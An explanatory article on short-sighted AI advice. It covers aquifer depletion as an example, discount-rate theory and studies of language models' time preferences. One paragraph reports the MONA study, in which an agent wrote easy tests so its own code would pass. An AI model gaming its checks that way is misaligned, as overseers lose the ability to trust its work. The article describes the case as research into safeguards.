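# Short-sightedness in AI advice: delayed, cumulative and future-generation harms

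## What it means for advice to be short-sighted

Advice is short-sighted when it gives delayed, diffuse or cumulative consequences less attention or weight than they deserve. This fault is also called temporal myopia. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now ask them how to farm, treat an illness, run a business or write a policy. In all these fields, some of the harm from a bad answer appears late or builds up from many small acts.

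A farmer in western Kansas might ask a chatbot for the cheapest way to irrigate a field of corn. This is a realistic request. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a 90-day trial, at two sites, of a WhatsApp chatbot that reads soil sensors and tells smallholders when to water. One message warned a cotton grower that no rain was due for five days and that the field needed water by the next evening. The Kansas farmer's water comes from the High Plains aquifer, a body of water-bearing rock under parts of eight states. In some areas, less than 40 percent of its original thickness remains, according to the Kansas Geological Survey's *KGS Report Assesses Health of the High Plains Aquifer*. The Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase* (April 2026) reports that water levels fell by an average of 0.57 feet a year between 1996 and 2025, and by 1.66 feet a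 year in the southwest of the state. Wet weather in 2025 raised levels by about 0.2 feet.

The chatbot might suggest pumping at night, when power is cheaper, without mentioning the aquifer. Whether and how that answer is short-sighted depends on the kind of harm involved and on why the chatbot left it out.

### Four features of the harm

Delayed harm comes long after the act that causes it, whoever suffers it. HPPR's *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas* (2026) describes one Kansas well where water stood about 95 feet down in 1966 and 157 feet down in January 2026. Diffuse harm reaches so many people that each bears little of it, as when one farm's pumping slightly reduces the water available to every other user of the aquifer. Cumulative harm comes from many acts that each do little or nothing noticeable alone, and philosophers disagree about how much of it to attribute to any single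 act. Finally, some harm falls on future people, meaning people not yet born when the chatbot gives its advice.

The aquifer example illustrates all four features, but it is a poor test because an answer that ignores the aquifer could be neglecting any of them. Each feature can also occur without the others. A thirty-year-old worker who cashes in a pension on a chatbot's advice may be poor at seventy. That harm is delayed, but it comes from one act and affects one living person. A shop that decides to add a hidden cent to every card payment takes a little from each of a million customers the same day. When a navigation app sends a thousand drivers down one lane, no single car makes much difference, but together they keep the few households there awake that night. Parents who follow bad advice about old lead paint while preparing a nursery can poison a child due next month, which harms a single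 future person within the year.

Delayed harms and harms to future generations are especially easy to confuse. KCUR (2023) interviewed Travis Leonard, a farmer in Haskell County, Kansas, who took over a farm with more than a dozen irrigation wells and had three left sixteen years later. That loss is bad for Leonard himself, not only for future generations. Similarly, *Intergenerational healthcare ethics* treats antibiotic resistance as a harm that people living today do to later birth cohorts of patients, but patients alive now catch resistant infections too.

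The effects of small acts can also accumulate in one person. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, cites families who describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, with social withdrawal and lost sleep. They rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. A tester who read the chatbot's replies one at a time would probably pass most of them.

### Four ways an answer can fail

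A developer first trains a chat model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits post-training with a growing share of recent gains in capability. In use, the model generates its reply from both the deploying company's standing instructions and the user's message. If the reply doesn't mention the aquifer, the reason may therefore be an instruction to keep replies short as much as a shortcoming in the model.

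An answer to the farmer can go wrong in these ways:

1. The model does not notice the harm, in the plain sense that the harm plays no part in producing the answer.
2. It notices the harm and gives it too little weight.
3. It forecasts the harm wrongly.
4. It recognises the harm and leaves it out of the reply.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a formal picture that helps to separate these. An agent with limited resources scores a plan by

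$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,U(s(t)),$$

where $U(s(t))$ is the welfare of all parties at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later welfare, and $H$ is the last step the agent works out. Depth is $H$, and whatever happens after it counts for nothing, however large. Breadth is how finely the agent distinguishes the parties and their interactions: an agent that lumps the farmer and the farmer's grandchildren together as "the farm" has to treat them alike. Too little breadth or depth corresponds to a failure to notice, and too small a $\gamma$ to underweighting. The model assumes that the agent knows the true laws of change, so a false belief about how farmers respond to new equipment lies outside it. So does omission, because an agent could score the plan perfectly and keep quiet.

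To test whether a model notices a harm, a researcher has to mix it in with other details without marking it as important. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them, a definition close to that of Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, first gave six models 12 vignettes from published work, in which the wording already marks what is important. In pairwise comparisons, 590 assessors judged the models' answers and the best of several human answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five skills. At identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had a fitted advantage equivalent to winning about 58 percent of its comparisons with people. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with the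 relevant features scattered among irrelevant ones, and several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer benchmark from the same group, MORPH-1K, supports a more favourable view. Even if newer models do better, a question that contains the words "given the state of the aquifer" cannot show whether a model would otherwise have overlooked the aquifer.

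A more direct measure is unprompted mention, which is when a model raises a consequence or an affected group that the request neither named nor asked about. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models foresee indirect harm, using 100 harmless-looking requests whose answers could cause it. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) covers requests that come with an image, and has a grader score each reply from 0 to 2 on its warning of the risk, its treatment of the consequences and its practical help. The grader also receives a description of the hidden danger, which helps because, as Kilov and colleagues point out, one model can judge another's moral sensitivity only if it already has the ability being tested. However, such a test covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

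High scores can also mislead. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 online posts with the highest-scoring human reply to each. The models used therapeutic language on every topic, while the humans used it on some topics and hardly at all on others. The coefficient of variation across topics (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the humans. By analogy, a model that ended every answer with a paragraph on sustainability would score well on the Kansas question without identifying anything specific to Kansas.

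A low score also does not show that the model missed the harm. To check, the researcher has to ask in a new conversation what the farmer's plan would do to the water supply over thirty years. If the model explains the depletion correctly, it had the knowledge but either left it out of the first reply or did not apply it. The second question cannot show which happened, because it prompts the model to consider the water supply. If a model writes out its reasoning before replying, and mentions the aquifer there but not in the reply, that is better evidence that it left the harm out. Even then, the omission may be defensible, because the farmer asked about cost and may know the state of the local wells better than the model does.

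Researchers can detect underweighting only when the harm is already stated in the choice. For example, a researcher can ask a model about an option that makes this season cheaper but causes a stated loss of water in twenty years, then vary the amounts until the recommendation flips. The amounts at that point show how much weight the model gives the later loss. Judging that weight too small also requires an assumption about the right weight, such as a discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which an adviser reduces the weight of a later cost or benefit.

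Graders can identify a wrong forecast only by checking it against facts about the world. If the chatbot brings up the aquifer and recommends more efficient nozzles to save water, a grader who counted unprompted mentions would give the answer full marks. *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell, 2014) evaluated this kind of conversion in western Kansas, where state and national programmes had subsidised it. An earlier version of the paper reports that the water applied to a given crop did not fall and that total extraction rose, because farmers changed what they grew.

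The Kansas Geological Survey agrees that efficient technology will not slow the decline without a binding agreement to pump less. It estimates that cutting pumping by 18 to 32 percent would keep water levels steady in most of the threatened areas for at least one to two decades. In a part of Sheridan County with a local plan to reduce pumping, water levels fell 2.0 feet a year in 2002–2012 and 0.5 feet a year in 2013–2022. Some of that difference may be due to weather, since this is a raw before-and-after comparison. Still, it suggests that the same nozzle advice could be right on one farm and wrong on another, depending on a local rule that the farmer may never mention.

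### Myopia in AI safety research

AI safety researchers already use "myopia" in a different sense, to describe a system that optimises only its current step. In reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a system by rewarding its actions, an ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. A myopic agent takes whichever action earns the most reward now, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero for its own future rewards.

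Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend this kind of short-sightedness as a possible safeguard for future, more capable systems. In one of their experiments, an ordinary agent learned to write very easy software tests in its first step so that its code would pass them in the second. Optimising one step at a time removed the incentive to do this. Their method restores foresight by having an overseer reward actions that look useful for the future. Temporal myopia is a fault in the advice, whatever the training method. A system trained one step at a time can give far-sighted advice if the overseer rewards answers that warn about the aquifer, and a system trained over long horizons can recommend draining it.

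### How people weigh later suffering

Coleman and DeSteno measured something similar in humans in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, which reports four experiments with 4,698 participants in the United States. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging either now or 25 years from now, and rated their own distress and her pain. Those who read the future version felt less distress, by 0.23 standard deviations (a small effect), but did not expect Mary to feel significantly less pain. The second experiment, with 672 people and a respiratory complaint, found a difference in distress of 0.28. Predicted pain was also slightly lower for the future version in both experiments (by 0.15 and 0.14), so people may expect future pain to be slightly milder, although a separate replication that asked only about pain found no difference.

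Participants in the second experiment also rated whether they would rather treat three people now or 300 people in fifty years, on a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300). The average answer was 3.20.

In the third experiment, 2,448 people split $20 between themselves and a clean-air charity, which the text described as helping people either today or 200 years from now. The researchers honoured the choices of five participants drawn at random. Gifts averaged $10.50 when the charity helped people today and $9.89 when it helped people in the future, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for reported empathy. The gap in empathy evidently overstates how differently people act. Empathy also shifts easily. In the last experiment, with 1,179 people, spending thirty seconds picturing the future sufferer's face and voice brought empathy back to the present-day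 level.

Moral concern also declines as people look further into the future. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Future-Thinking*, found a bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 people, and a preprint by Law and Syropoulos (2023) describes a progressive decline in felt obligation, concern and willingness to help. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* notes that most people do seem to value the welfare of future generations for its own sake. But Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, cite estimates from American samples that only 3 to 20 percent of people care equally about all future generations, however distant. In their own three studies, with 8,775 people, a thought exercise about harm to later generations raised concern for them. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they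 took the extra from their own groups.

It may be partly reasonable to care less about people who will live further in the future, because an attempt to help people in a thousand years is less likely to work. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law and three co-authors, 2024) tested this in six studies with 5,095 people. In the first, 246 participants chose repeatedly between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a stated certainty between 0 and 100 percent. Anyone who counted only expected lives would be indifferent at 10 percent, whatever the date, since a tenth of ten lives is one. Participants demanded more certainty the later the ten people lived. The task fixed the odds, so uncertainty cannot explain that rise unless participants doubted the stated odds, which would be reasonable for outcomes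 as far as 100,000 years away.

These studies relied heavily on Prolific, an online survey panel, and Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 90 percent of responses on such platforms may be compromised. That range is too wide to correct for, but it is a reason to treat the exact effect sizes as uncertain.

A model can match human judgments perfectly and still be short-sighted, because temporal myopia depends on how much weight consequences merit, which people can misjudge. A model that preferred three patients now to 300 in fifty years would agree with the average participant in Coleman and DeSteno's survey, but it would be short-sighted on any view that gives the 300 anything near equal weight. Kanwal and colleagues similarly point out that a model that learns to imitate human judgments may also copy the limits of human reasoning.

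## How much less a later harm should count

To call an answer short-sighted, a critic needs a view about how much the later harm deserves to count. Economists usually express that view as a discount rate. At a constant yearly rate $r$, a harm of size $A$ that arrives after $t$ years has a present value of

$$V=\frac{A}{(1+r)^{t}}.$$

This is exponential discounting. A harm of €1 million in 100 years counts today as about €370,000 at 1 percent, €52,000 at 3 percent and €7,600 at 5 percent. A city that applied the 5 percent rate would refuse to spend €10,000 now to prevent it. The choice of rate matters much less over a farmer's working life than over centuries:

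| Years until a €1 million harm | Value at 1% | Value at 3% | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €742,000 | €412,000 | €231,000 |
| 100 | €370,000 | €52,000 | €7,600 |
| 200 | €137,000 | €2,700 | €58 |

Most of the dispute is about whether $A$ should measure money or welfare and why $r$ should be above zero, neither of which the formula determines.

### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

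People's own choices often fit a different curve. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, cites studies suggesting that individuals apply lower rates to longer delays. The usual hyperbolic form is

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $D$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. With $k=0.25$ and delays in years, waiting one year instead of none cuts the value by a fifth, while waiting 101 years instead of 100 cuts it by less than 1 percent. The €1 million harm a century away then counts as about €38,000, five times its value at a constant 5 percent. So someone can be very impatient about next year and still give the next century more weight than many economists do.

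The drawback is that hyperbolic discounters reverse their own plans. Suppose a farmer with $k=0.25$ can pump a block of groundwater in year 10 for a gain of €100,000, or leave it until year 14 for a gain of €150,000. Today those gains count as €28,600 and €33,300, so the farmer plans to wait. In year 10 the first gain counts as the full €100,000 and the second as €75,000, so the farmer pumps. The preference changes after year 6, although the farmer has learned nothing new.

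An exponential discounter would not do this, because only the four years between the two dates affect the comparison. At 5 percent, the farmer would prefer to wait whenever they considered the question. The farmer usually consults a chatbot in year 10. If the chatbot treats that day's preference as final, it helps undo the farmer's earlier plan.

### The Ramsey rule

Many economists and governments build their discount rate from the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

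$$r=\delta+\eta g.$$

Greaves derives it from a simple choice. A planner who wants the largest total welfare over time can give up some consumption now so that people have more later. A small project of this kind raises the total only if its yearly return exceeds $r$.

The term $\delta$ (delta) is the rate at which welfare itself counts less with each year of delay. If it is zero, a headache in 2126 counts as much as the same one today. The term $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ (eta) measures how fast an extra euro loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, a person with twice the consumption gains half as much from an extra euro; if it is 2, they gain a quarter as much.

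One way to choose $\eta$ is a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which Greaves describes. Money passes in a leaky bucket from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, and the reader decides how much may leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Accepting a loss of up to 60 percent implies an $\eta$ of 1, and accepting up to 84 percent implies an $\eta$ of 2.

If $\delta$ is zero, $\eta$ is 1 and growth is 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent. After a century of such growth, people would be about seven times as rich, so losing a euro would hurt them about a seventh as much. Their welfare still matters as much as ours. The lost euro counts for less only because they are richer, as it would for a rich person today.

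The growth argument has limits that matter for advice:

- Growth is hard to predict. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, project growth per head in 2100 of 1.8 percent without AI, 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology, and 4.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution. With $\eta$ at 1, that range alone moves the discount rate for that year by 2.3 points. If people become poorer, $g$ is negative and a later loss can count for more than the same loss today.
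- The rule uses average consumption. The people who bear a particular harm may be poorer than the people who benefit now, however rich the average person becomes.
- Some goods become scarcer as incomes rise. Before discounting the loss of an aquifer, an adviser has to value the water at what it will be worth when it is gone.
- The argument applies to money and goods. If $A$ already measures welfare, such as a year of painful illness, growth gives no reason to shrink it, and only $\delta$ remains.

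Uncertainty is another reason to discount later harms without treating later people as less important. A harm with a 30 percent chance of happening should count for about 30 percent of its size, whether it is due next week or next century. The risk of extinction works the same way. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity dies out, there is about a 90 percent chance that anyone will be alive in a century to suffer the harm.

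Uncertainty about the discount rate itself, by contrast, is a reason to give distant harms more weight. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the present values that different rates produce. If 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right, the €1 million harm in 100 years counts as about €189,000. That is equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent midpoint, and the equivalent rate keeps falling as the delay grows. Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead gives the opposite result, but Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance also used falling rates, down to 1 percent for effects more than 200 years away.

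A single discount rate can combine all these reasons. When researchers fit a rate to a language model's choices, they cannot tell from the rate alone whether it reflects expected growth, doubt about the outcome or less weight given to people who live later.

### The case against pure time preference

Pure time preference is what remains of $\delta$ after removing the risk of extinction. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible", and Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, cite Derek Parfit for the view that remoteness in time has no moral significance in itself. The argument has three premises:

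1. A given amount of suffering is equally bad whoever undergoes it. Greaves lists the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick among those who took this kind of impartiality as basic.
2. The date of the suffering makes no difference in itself, just as its location makes none.
3. Anything that tends to come with a later date, such as greater wealth or more doubt, already has its own place in the calculation.

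If all three are true, $\delta$ should include only the risk that nobody will be there. Any further reduction either double-counts growth or uncertainty, or treats people as less important because of when they live. The argument concerns how bad later suffering is and leaves aside the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices also affect which people come to exist.

Tyler Cowen defends the conclusion with a case that does not rely on comparing different people. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next without changing anyone else's. The later life seems plainly better. Yet with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a life worth 110 units that starts in a hundred years counts for about 41, less than a life worth 100 that starts today.

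Pure time preference also has the odd implication that a death in 1826 was worse than the same death now, if the weight of welfare falls steadily from earlier dates to later ones. A defender can avoid this by discounting only welfare in the future of whoever is judging, but then the judgment changes as time passes. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts his future enjoyment by 60 percent a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day and regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves considers this less serious than the farmer's reversal, because Ben never tries to undo his own plan.

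### Replies from markets, families and sacrifice

William Nordhaus, the economist who built the DICE model of climate and the economy, argued that analysts should base the discount rate on goods on the return on investment observed in markets, rather than derive it from ethics. In a 2007 article that Greaves quotes, he cited figures of around 6 percent. On this view, market rates reflect how willing people are to give up consumption now for consumption later, and a government that overrides them imposes its advisers' morality on everyone else.

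Savings are weak evidence about what people owe to strangers, because much saving is for the saver's own old age. The survey by Coleman and DeSteno is better evidence. Anyone who would treat three patients now rather than 300 in fifty years, with both outcomes certain, discounts lives by more than 9.6 percent a year. But that rate only describes a preference, and people not yet born had no part in forming it. The economist Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of present citizens, whereas Arthur Pigou thought it was also a trustee for the unborn. Market data cannot show which of them is right. Market returns also leave out harm to third parties, such as a drop in the water level of a neighbour's well.

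Nordhaus's argument is stronger when applied to other uses of the money. At 5 percent, €7,600 grows to €1 million in a century. If someone will actually invest that sum and pass the proceeds to the people who suffer the harm, spending €50,000 on prevention serves those people badly. But a farmer who saves on irrigation and spends the savings on a holiday has not compensated anyone. Greaves therefore separates whether a project is better than consuming the money now from whether it is better than the best alternative investment.

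Another defence rejects impartiality as a guide to action. Kenneth Arrow argued that we may favour our own generation, just as we may care more for our children than for strangers. Cowen and Parfit reply that later welfare can be just as valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximise the total. A yearly percentage also represents special obligations poorly, since a stranger alive today is no closer to the farmer than one born in 2126, and the farmer's grandchildren are closer than both. One philosopher surveyed by Nesje and colleagues drew on the Confucian idea of differentiated love to support a rate that starts above zero and falls to zero within a few generations. Such a rate represents partiality more plausibly than a constant one.

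Arrow's other objection is that a zero rate demands too much. On some plausible assumptions, Arrow calculated, it would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. A simple growth model shows where such figures come from. If capital always earns a return $\rho$ and population is constant, the Ramsey rule implies that the best share of income to save is

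$$s=\frac{\rho-\delta}{\eta\rho}.$$

With $\delta$ at zero this is $1/\eta$, or two-thirds when $\eta$ is 1.5. Raising $\eta$ to 3 would bring it down to one-third by giving more weight to the poorer present generation. So would raising $\delta$ to 2.5 percent, if $\eta$ stays at 1.5 and the return is 5 percent, but a death in a century would then count for about a twelfth of a death today. Raising $\eta$ looks like the better remedy, because the complaint is that the poor would be sacrificing for the rich. An $\eta$ of 3 is within the range of 2 to 4 that Gollier inferred from people's insurance choices, though attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to views about inequality.

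A more technical objection is that the sum of welfare over an infinite future may not be finite, in which case an analyst cannot rank the options. Partha Dasgupta answers that any positive $\delta$, however small, makes the sum finite as long as welfare at each date has an upper limit. The objection therefore does not justify a rate as high as 1 or 3 percent.

These replies do not make a good case for counting suffering less merely because it happens later, but they do show that a zero rate of pure time preference is not a complete guide to what people must do.

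### How much turned on δ in the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

In 2006, the British government's Stern Review, led by Nicholas Stern, called for rapid and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, whereas Nordhaus favoured a gradual start. The Review set $\delta$ at 0.1 percent only to account for the risk of extinction, so its pure time preference was zero. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, its discount rate was 1.4 percent.

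Dasgupta (2006) isolated the effect of $\delta$ by comparing estimates of the damage done by one more ton of carbon emissions. Nordhaus, starting with a $\delta$ of 3 percent that declined over three centuries, estimated about $13. The Review's central estimate was about $310. Replacing Nordhaus's $\delta$ with the Review's in the DICE model raised his estimate to about $150, more than eleven times the original. The other differences between the two analyses accounted for the remaining factor of two. Both analyses set $\eta$ at 1, so it could not explain the gap.

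The choice of $\delta$ mattered less in the later version of the dispute. Greaves lists Nordhaus's 2008 values as a $\delta$ of 1 percent, an $\eta$ of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which give a discount rate of 5 percent. The €1 million harm in 100 years is worth €7,600 at that rate and about €249,000 at Stern's. Using Stern's $\delta$ with Nordhaus's other values raises the €7,600 to about €18,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about how much richer later people will be and how much weight to give a loss to richer people. So two analysts can almost agree on how much later people matter morally and still recommend different policies.

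Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, replied that many critics had misapplied standard discounting, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage could be. The Ramsey rule suits small changes along a growth path that the analyst takes as given. Severe warming could change the path itself, and then the analyst has to compare whole futures. The rule therefore suits advice about one farm's pumps better than advice about national water policy.

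A later survey of 197 economists and 29 philosophers by Nesje and colleagues found more agreement than the dispute might suggest. It asked about discounting over horizons of at least a century. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5 percent among economists and zero among philosophers. A discount rate of 2 percent was acceptable to 77 percent of economists and to all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. Fewer than 20 percent of economists and only one philosopher would accept rates above 5 percent. Only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence.

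Changing the discount rate by one percentage point has large effects. Nesje and colleagues note that New York State raised its estimate of the damage caused by a ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 by using a rate of 2 percent instead of 3. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, describes the debate over the rate as still unresolved and proposes using a range of rates. A planner would calculate how far each policy falls short of the best one at every rate in the range, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

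### What an adviser can leave out

With this much disagreement, giving the future a low weight is not by itself an error. If a chatbot tells the Kansas farmer that cheap pumping will leave less water in thirty years, and still recommends it on the basis of a 5 percent discount rate, it takes a position that some serious economists share. A critic would have to show that the assumptions behind that rate, about growth, the odds or the value of the water, were wrong for this farm.

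Leaving the loss out is much harder to defend. Suppose the cheaper plan saves €2,000 now and will certainly destroy water worth €100,000 in thirty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the loss counts as about €23,000, more than eleven times the saving. The saving outweighs the loss only at rates above about 14 percent. If the loss has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the break-even rate falls to about 5.5 percent, and a short answer might reasonably leave the loss out. In cases like this, how foreseeable the harm is can matter more than any view about pure time preference.

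Most arguments for discounting later harms do not justify leaving them out of advice. A farmer cannot apply a personal discount rate to a loss they have never heard of, so respecting their preferences is a reason to mention it. Special obligations to family may give the farmer's grandchildren a stronger claim than strangers have. The objection that counting later harms would require excessive sacrifice does not apply to a one-sentence warning, which requires almost none. A high constant discount rate can justify ignoring harms two centuries away, unless they are enormous, but not large losses within the farmer's lifetime.

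Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over long horizons a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind it. An adviser can state those considerations directly: how much water the plan will probably use up, when, how certain that is, and who will have to manage without it. The farmer can then decide how much a personal loss in thirty years matters. If the loss falls on neighbours or future people, the farmer's own patience does not settle how much it should count.

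## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers have estimated discount rates for language models since 2023, nearly always from choices about money. Some models look several times more patient than people, others turn down twenty times as much money rather than wait a week, and one small model, Qwen3-4B, has done both.

### Fitting a curve to choices

The standard instrument is a series of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Suppose someone can have $31 today or $85 in seven days. Under the hyperbolic formula, with the delay in days, the two are equally attractive when

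$$k=\frac{85/31-1}{7}\approx 0.25.$$

Anyone who takes the $31 has a $k$ above 0.25, and anyone who waits has a lower one. The item comes from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 such choices that Kris Kirby and colleagues used to compare heroin users with other people. The break-even $k$ varies from item to item, so the answers together narrow down the respondent's own value. People are rarely perfectly consistent, so the researcher picks the value that agrees with the most answers.

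Another method is to vary one of the sums until the choice flips, repeat this at several delays, and draw a curve through the flipping points. A third treats each choice as partly random. If the sooner option is worth $U_s$ to the chooser and the later one $U_l$, after discounting, the chance of choosing the sooner option is

$$P(\text{sooner})=\frac{U_s^{1/\mu}}{U_s^{1/\mu}+U_l^{1/\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ measures noise. With values of 50 and 60, the chooser takes the worse, sooner option 45 percent of the time if $\mu$ is 1 and 14 percent of the time if it is 0.1. The researcher then looks for the discount rate and noise level that make the observed answers most likely.

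All these methods return a number even if the respondent has no stable preference. This is the main worry when they are used on language models, and a modest one when they are used on people.

### Early models looked impatient

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, fitted a noisy-choice model to answers from OpenAI's GPT models and found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very impatient. When they compared languages, the 95 percent interval for the yearly discount rate was 172 to 195 percent for languages whose grammar marks the future only weakly and 195 to 221 percent for those that mark it strongly. At a rate of 200 percent, a dollar received in a year is worth 33 cents today. Goli and Singh judged these rates notably larger than those found in people.

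Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked models to choose between $1,000 at a date from one month to fifty years away and a smaller sum immediately. They asked each question 100 times and defined the point of indifference as the sum at which the model chose the immediate money half the time. Before fitting a hyperbolic discount curve, they checked that a model valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew and that it preferred some money to none. Only three of the nine models passed, and all three discounted more steeply than people had in earlier experiments. The other six answered too erratically to classify as patient or impatient.

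### A curve's shape and its steepness

GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a different sum one to sixty months later fit a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. Among models whose choices are consistent enough to produce a curve, hyperbolas also tend to fit the larger ones better.

GPT-4o's good fit to a hyperbola shows that its answers had a regular pattern, unlike those of most models in the test by Ross and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the model cares a lot about the long run. A hyperbola flattens out where an exponential keeps falling, but how steeply it falls depends on $k$. With a $k$ of 0.001 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $91. With a $k$ of 0.1, it is worth $9. A very impatient model could therefore fit a hyperbola as well as a patient one.

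### Telling a model to think ahead

If a model's time preference is unsuitable, the easiest remedy would be to instruct it to adopt a different one. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models. Each model saw a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. The model reported where it would first switch to the later payment. The researchers repeated the task after telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

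The researchers then compared the average discount factor (the share of a payment's value that remains after the extra three-week delay) under the two instructions. The largest possible gap was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to it. GPT-4o discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when told that they were living through a disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference for any of the models.

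Some of the other models gave the same answer on every trial, and some answered almost at random. When asked what they would do with 19 cents, Gemini and Qwen models often declined to state a preference, which is a reasonable reply.

The task is also too coarse to identify the kind of patience that matters for climate or groundwater. Its smallest step is one cent in twenty over three weeks, which compounds to about 143 percent a year. A model that discounted at 1 percent a year would switch at the same question as one that discounted at 140 percent. The experiment can therefore show whether an instruction changes a model's choices, but not whether a model that accepts the later payment would give much weight to a loss thirty years away.

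### Answers that do not look like discounting

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did not assume that a discount curve existed. They varied the delay $d$ between two payments and the premium $r$ for waiting, as a share of the smaller sum, and fitted

$$P(\text{later})=\sigma(b_0+b_d\,d+b_p\,r),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, so the premium it needs is

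$$r^{*}=-\frac{b_0+b_d\,d}{b_p}.$$

For anyone who discounts the future, $b_d$ is negative and $b_p$ positive, and the required premium rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the required premium fell as the delay grew. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Tak and colleagues conclude that reasoning models differ systematically from people in how they value delayed money.

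This evidence does not show that Qwen3-4B is patient. If a person asked for a 20 percent premium to wait a month but only 10 percent to wait a year, we would suspect that they had misunderstood the question rather than think them far-sighted. Tak and colleagues ran this test with the model's reasoning switched on because models that answered without reasoning often broke basic rules of consistent choice. In their gambling tests, the model followed expected value closely, so its trouble with delays was not a general inability to compare sums.

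### One questionnaire, two answers

The most thorough study so far is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026). They gave Kirby's questionnaire to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model. All four models answered more patiently than the people without a drug habit in Kirby's study, with a fitted $k$ of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three, compared with about 0.013 for the people. $100 in 100 days is worth $80 today at a $k$ of 0.0025, $86 at 0.0016 and $43 at 0.013.

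The researchers tried a second method on the same 27 items. They held the immediate sum and the delay fixed, and raised the later sum to as much as twenty times the immediate sum to find where the model switched to choosing it. The switching points found for Qwen3-4B implied a median $k$ of 0.018, which is less patient than the human controls. For Qwen3-8B the median was 0.057, but the search found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 items.

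| Respondent and method | Fitted rate | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | $k$ = 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | $k$ = 0.0025 | $80 |
| GPT models in 2023, noisy-choice model | 172–221% a year | $73–76 |
| People without a drug habit, questionnaire | $k$ = 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B, median switching point | $k$ = 0.018 | $36 |
| People in treatment for heroin use, questionnaire | $k$ = 0.025 | $29 |
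| Qwen3-8B, median switching point | $k$ = 0.057 | $15 |

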